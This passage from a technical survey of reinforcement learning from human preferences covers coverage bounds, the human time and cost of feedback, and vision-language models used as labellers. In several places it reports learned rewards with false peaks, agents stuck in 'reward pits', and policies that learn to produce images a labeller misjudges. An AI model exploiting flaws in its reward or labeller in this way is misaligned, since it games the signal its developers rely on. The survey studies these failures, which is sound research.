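Known features are the least realistic assumption. A deep reward model learns both its features and their weights from the same comparisons. If no labelled clip shows a broken vase, the network may have no feature for vases, and the gap won't show up in a matrix of feature differences. The analysis of general rewards does not assume fixed features, but for a large network the class $\mathcal{G}$ is so broad that coverage is very hard to achieve.

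Pessimism is also harder to put into practice. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not work directly with a neural network, and suggest approximating it with offline algorithms such as CQL and IQL, or with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The guarantee holds only if the learner's set of plausible rewards includes the true one. An ensemble of three networks doesn't ensure this, nor does the learned discriminator that Tien and colleagues used to keep their robots near the data. This may be why the discriminator penalty made results worse, and why the cautious version of UBP2 performed so badly.

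Zhou and Biyik's subspace filter comes closer to the theory because it tracks a proper region of plausible weights, but it chooses its 200 directions from the first eight answers and never changes them. If the true reward depends on something outside those directions, later answers can't correct the error.

The bounds are also far too loose to use for deciding how much feedback to collect. The true rewards in Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks were second-degree polynomials of the observations. HalfCheetah's standard observation has 17 numbers, which give $d = 170$ linear and quadratic features, so a linear reward model would fit the theory well. But $d^3$ alone is almost 5 million, while the deep network needed about 700 answers.

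Real teachers break the Bradley-Terry assumption, and some violations matter more than others. Kong and Yang's analysis allows random mistakes even in obvious cases, as long as the right answer remains more likely. A teacher who never notices vases is a bigger problem, because more answers only make the learner more certain that vases don't matter. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) limits the total amount by which the answers depart from the assumed model. It proves upper and lower bounds on regret that depend on this amount, and the lower bound implies that some loss from such errors is unavoidable.

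People may also judge a trajectory by something other than the sum of its rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks that count as a success only if every step succeeds. They prove that learning such a task with $H$ steps from recorded outcomes can take on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, or about a million for 20 steps, even when the data cover single steps well.

Despite these gaps, coverage explains several of the experimental failures. The early questions in Pong were about a beginner's play, which didn't include winning shots, and Tien and colleagues' recordings didn't include an arm spinning fast. In McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, hardly any labelled clips showed the outside room, where the learned reward had false peaks. In each case, the reward model could fit its labels and still be badly wrong about behaviour that the policy later found.

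Their HalfCheetah result fits these theorems less well. The theorems assume that the learner can find the best policy for whatever reward it has, so they compare only the finished policies. The new HalfCheetah agents may have failed earlier in training, because the frozen reward gave them too little guidance on how to start running. A reward can rank the best gait first and still be almost impossible to learn from, and none of these bounds measures how hard a reward is to learn from.

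## What feedback costs when people give it

Theoretical bounds and most experiments measure feedback by the number of answers people give. Anyone planning a project also needs to know how many hours people will spend and when they must be available. Two methods that use the same number of answers can differ greatly in both.

### The price of an answer

In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and had them compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The researchers put the cost of 5,000 answers at about $36, based on five hours of work at the US minimum wage. The computing for an Atari run cost about $25 for about a day on a rented machine.

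The table applies the same rates to other budgets, at 7.25 dollars an hour.

| Answers | Where the budget comes from | Human time | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | PEBBLE, teaching a two-legged walk | 10–17 minutes | 1–2 |
| 700 | 2017 method, simulated robots | 35–58 minutes | 4–7 |
| 5,500 | 2017 method, Atari | 4.6–7.6 hours | 33–55 |
| 50,000 | PEBBLE, hardest robot-arm tasks | 42–69 hours | 302–503 |

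Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on feedback would bring diminishing returns, because the answers already cost about as much as the computing. But the cost of the answers depends on who gives them. If the task needs an engineer paid 60 dollars an hour, the same five hours cost 300 dollars, twelve times the cost of the computing.

The time per answer also depends on the length of the clips. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer ones, the time grew in proportion to the length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which time was proportional to length. Longer clips were more useful per answer but less useful per frame. The 2017 experiments collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier methods that had people compare whole runs, but took less than ten times as much human time.

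### Being on call

Label counts don't include the time between labelling sessions. In the human runs of Ibarz and colleagues, people labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent completed about 12 of its 500 rounds of training between sessions. A full run therefore takes more than ten days and about 42 sessions. Under the published schedule, the first session after the initial batch would have about 570 questions and take 45 minutes at the researchers' rate of 750 answers an hour. The last would have about 60 questions and take five minutes. Answering all the questions takes nine hours in total, but someone has to be available day and night for ten days.

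The agent kept training between sessions, so a person's answer could arrive more than a million steps after the behaviour it described, whereas the scripted teacher answered after every 100,000 steps. Some of the difference between human and scripted results in these experiments may therefore come from the delay rather than from worse judgement. A developer could pause the agent until the person answers, but the computer would then sit idle.

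Irregular attendance can also affect the results. The 2017 contractors worked at uneven rates, which may have concentrated their labels on a narrow range of behaviour. On Hopper, one contractor did not follow the usual schedule, and the agent's progress became irregular.

Feedback on old recordings avoids most of this. If fifty people split 5,000 recorded pairs, each could finish labeling in under ten minutes, at whatever time suited them. Some query-free methods, such as OPRL, choose each question based on earlier answers. This gives people less freedom over when they answer, but they wait only for the reward model to update, not for a policy to train.

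### Demonstrations and repeated work

The expert recorded between 12 and 84 minutes of play for each of the nine Atari games. The recordings total 5.6 hours, less than the nine hours of answers in the full schedule for a single game. Ibarz and colleagues included this playing time as human effort when they estimated that demonstrations typically halve the time needed. They did not count practice or discarded attempts, and a skilled player probably costs more per hour than someone who only has to recognise good play.

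Published feedback budgets usually describe one run, so the human time needed for repeated runs is easy to overlook. If a developer tries four network designs with five random seeds each, and every run uses 5,500 answers, query-driven training would take 92 to 153 hours of human time, while one fixed set of answers could serve all 20 runs. This may be why both Atari papers report only one run per task with human teachers but average several runs with scripted ones.

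| Cost | Feedback before training | Feedback during training |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 3–5 seconds for short clips | the same |
| Number of answers | may include many about behaviour the policy never produces | can focus on what the policy does |
| Availability | any time, with many people at once | sessions throughout training |
| Waiting | little or none | the person waits for the agent, or the agent trains on old answers |
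| Demonstrations | the main expense for methods such as T-REX | optional |
| Training another agent | no new answers | new answers, or a frozen reward that may fail |

For one agent in a fast simulator, continuing to give feedback takes little extra effort, perhaps an afternoon of someone's attention. That effort grows with the length of the training run and the number of agents, which matter much more than the effort each answer takes.

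### How human answers differ from scripted ones

Most published budgets are for scripted teachers, and people often need to give more answers to get the same result. Christiano and colleagues found that on the simulated robots, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. At half the efficiency, matching 700 scripted answers would take 1,400 human ones, or 70 to 117 minutes. On most of the Atari games, human answers did as well as the same number of scripted ones or slightly worse. They often did about as well as 40% fewer scripted ones, in which case 5,500 human answers would match about 3,300 scripted ones.

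People did better than the scripted teacher on Ant. Their instructions were to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and this helped it learn to walk. The benchmark's own reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In Enduro, where a scripted teacher has hardly any progress to reward, people rewarded any move towards passing another car, and the agent scored higher than one trained on the game's true score with a similar algorithm.

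On Q\*bert, by contrast, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. The researchers suspect short clips of the game are confusing.

Attempts to guide the agent can also backfire. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip but, judging by their labels, they favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Human feedback was clearly worse than scripted feedback on that game and on Breakout and Pong, where annotators valued hitting the ball above scoring. It was better on Beam Rider and similar on most other games.

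Labelling mistakes explain only part of this. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. When the researchers gave the scripted teacher similar error rates, scores barely changed on most games but fell significantly on Montezuma's Revenge.

Some differences between people and scripted teachers matter less than they seem to. In Q\*bert, where the player scores by covering tiles, people judging short clips did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two. The reward learned from their answers still followed the game's score well over 1,000 steps.

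### Researchers as teachers

Researchers have answered the questions themselves to teach behaviours that have no written reward. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used 900 answers to teach a Hopper to do repeated backflips and 800 to teach a half-cheetah to move forward on one leg, each in under an hour. They also used about 1,300 answers to teach an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

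In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues taught a Hopper to backflip and a cart to swing a pole with 50 answers each, and a quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. They could also teach variations, such as waving a different leg or spinning the other way. Each behaviour took at most an hour of human time. At five seconds each, 50 answers take about four minutes, so answering may have been a small part of that hour.

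The drop from 900 answers to 50 is impressive, but neither paper scored the backflips, so the two Hoppers may not be equally good at them. The teachers also knew how the algorithm worked and what they wanted to see. These trials show that a few minutes of consistent answers can be enough, though a contractor working from a two-sentence description might need more.

### A user study of better questions

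More recent work tries to learn more from each answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that learns from demonstrations in which the teacher neglected some feature of the task. For example, someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to how close the cup gets to a person. The robot asks preference queries about the neglected feature instead of requesting another demonstration, which would put the burden back on someone who has already struggled to convey it.

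The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The robot starts with a belief about the weights, called an "informed prior". This prior keeps what the demonstrations conveyed well, discards their misleading evidence about the neglected feature, and puts the weights of irrelevant features near zero. The robot then asks the questions with the highest information gain, which tend to be about the neglected feature. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

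Twelve participants each tried all four combinations of an ordinary or informed prior, with or without an explanation. For each combination, they answered ten questions on each of two tasks, for a total of 80 questions per person. The table shows the effect on the learned reward and on what participants reported. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors.

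| Effect | Partial eta squared | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Informed prior on the learned reward | 0.920 | < 0.001 |
| Explanation on the learned reward | 0.867 | < 0.001 |
| Extra gain from combining the two | 0.582 | 0.002 |
| Explanation on how easy the questions felt | 0.582 | 0.002 |
| Explanation on understanding their purpose | 0.377 | 0.026 |
| Explanation on feeling able to express what the robot needed to learn | 0.212 | 0.113 |
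| Explanation on reported workload | 0.598 | 0.002 |

These effects are very large, partly because each person served as their own comparison. They reflect how consistent the improvement was, not how much better the robot behaved. Every condition used a correct diagnosis of what the demonstrations had missed, which a real robot would have to work out itself. In simulations where the robot made its own diagnosis, the informed prior improved the score by 13% on average after five questions and by 11% after ten.

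If people who are given an explanation think only about the feature it names, their answers give no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the gains from explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance everything. The participants didn't significantly prefer any of the four versions.

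Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of answering questions with that of 12 different people who had corrected a robot by physically moving its arm. On a 100-point scale, physical demand was 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 and 24.2, a difference that could be due to chance. There is therefore good evidence that comparisons take less physical effort than demonstrations, but not that they take less mental effort.

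The study has no policy that changes between questions, so it can't compare feedback before and during training. It does show that telling people why the robot is asking can save them more effort than the number of labels indicates. Its size is typical of this field, since the user studies of SDP, OPRL and residual reward models had 5 to 16 participants.

### Choosing the kind of feedback

A robot could also ask for different kinds of feedback at different times. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a robot that has to learn which of its actions cause harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. It can ask a person to approve actions, rank them, correct them or demonstrate safe ones. It picks the format $f$ with the highest value of

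$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}.$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the chance that the person will respond in format $f$, and $C(f)$ is the time or effort that format takes. $V_f$ measures how much the robot's model still differs from the feedback after a round in that format. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely received. In it, $t$ is the current round, $n_f$ is the number of times the format has been used, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

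Suppose a person responds to 90% of requests for approval, at a cost of 1, and to 50% of requests for corrections, at a cost of 4. If the remaining disagreement is 0.6 for approvals and 0.1 for corrections, the first term is 1.5 for approvals and 1.25 for corrections, so the robot asks for approvals even though corrections teach it more.

Across four simulated domains, this method caused about as many side effects as the alternatives, or fewer. Of the feedback formats used alone, corrections needed the least feedback, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. Combining formats usually helped, but asking for demonstrations first worked better in a box-pushing task, while asking for corrections first worked better in the vase task.

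Using the formula requires knowing in advance how much of a burden each format places on the person and how likely they are to respond. The researchers also assumed that people would answer immediately and accurately, and left user studies to future work. The results support mixing formats, but they don't measure how much human time this would save.

### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about pictures. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the person in PEBBLE's loop with such a model. The model receives two images of the agent's behaviour and a short description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer". It describes and compares the images, then responds to a second prompt by turning that analysis into a preference. If it reports no difference, the program discards the pair. In a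 separate test on four tasks, asking for the analysis first led to better policies on three.

The budgets ranged from 500 to 20,000 queries per task. At three to five seconds each, 20,000 answers would take a person 17 to 28 hours and cost $121 to $201 at the minimum wage. The method matched or beat a scripted teacher on six of seven tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and carrying a glass of water. It did worse on folding a cloth, where the developers' quota allowed only 500 queries. It beat the scripted teacher on Sweep Into, perhaps because the benchmark's reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

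Wang and colleagues break down the model's errors by how much the two images differ in progress towards the goal. On every task, the model gave more right answers than wrong ones, and its accuracy generally rose as the difference grew. The rewards learned from its answers were noisy, and on Sweep Into, the predicted reward was not highest where an expert's run had made the most progress.

The researchers also made the images easy to judge by moving the camera, starting the gripper near the object and making the robot transparent so it didn't hide the object. The models they used, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, date from 2023, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

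Automatic answers aren't necessarily faster than human ones. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a later Gemini model took about five seconds per query. At that speed, 20,000 queries sent one at a time take about 28 hours. Using a model does save on wages, and it can answer at any hour.

Ghosh and colleagues reduce the number of slow queries with ROVED, which gets most of its labels from a much smaller model that measures how well each image matches the task description. It prefers the clip with the higher total match and takes under 0.009 seconds, more than 500 times as fast. These labels are too crude to use alone, so ROVED compares each one with the reward model's prediction:

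1. If the two roughly agree, it keeps the label.
2. If the reward model gives the label a probability below one in a thousand, it reverses the label.
3. If the pair falls in between, it may send it to a more reliable teacher, which can be a person or a large vision-language model.

The reliable teacher's answers also improve the small model. Across eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with about half as many of these answers on most tasks and 80% fewer on Drawer Open. Reusing a small model from a related task raised the reduction to 75–90%, not counting the answers used for the first task. With a large vision-language model as the reliable teacher, 10,000 queries did as well as 20,000. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of the method on five tasks, where it also halved the number of reliable answers.

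Ghosh and colleagues also found that the small model had to learn how actions change what the camera sees. Without that training, success rose while reliable answers were still coming in but later declined. They explain that those answers were about a weak policy's behaviour, so the small model judged badly once the policy improved. Automatic labelling can therefore have the same coverage problem as a reward model trained on early clips.

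### Does this weaken the case for query-free learning?

Automatic labellers also reduce the human effort that query-free methods require. In *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024), a vision-language model compares random pairs of images from old recordings, and the system learns a reward from these comparisons, then trains a policy offline. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) gives a vision-language model three frames from each clip, because a single image conveys too little about behaviour, and trains the policy without a separate reward network.

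But query-driven training benefits more, because it no longer needs someone on call for days, and each new agent requires computing instead of another round of human work. Where images show clearly whether the agent is succeeding, collecting all the feedback in advance loses most of its advantage in human labor. Offline methods still don't need to run a half-trained policy on a real robot or patient.

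The remaining work is checking the labeller. Random errors are manageable, and a different loss function can help. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that mean absolute error suits noisy labels better than cross-entropy. If the reward model gives a label a probability of 0.1%, the cross-entropy loss is 6.9, ten times as high as for a label with a probability of 50%. The absolute error is only twice as high, so labels that the reward model rates as very unlikely have less influence.

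Consistent errors are harder to deal with. A labeller that keeps answering during training can judge new behaviour, but it may misjudge the same kind of image throughout, and the policy can learn to produce such images. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy may inherit the labeller's biases, and they recommend examining the policy's behaviour before any safety-critical use. ROVED's reliable human teacher may not catch these errors either, because the teacher sees only pairs on which the small model and the reward model disagree. If both models make the same mistake, ROVED keeps the wrong label.
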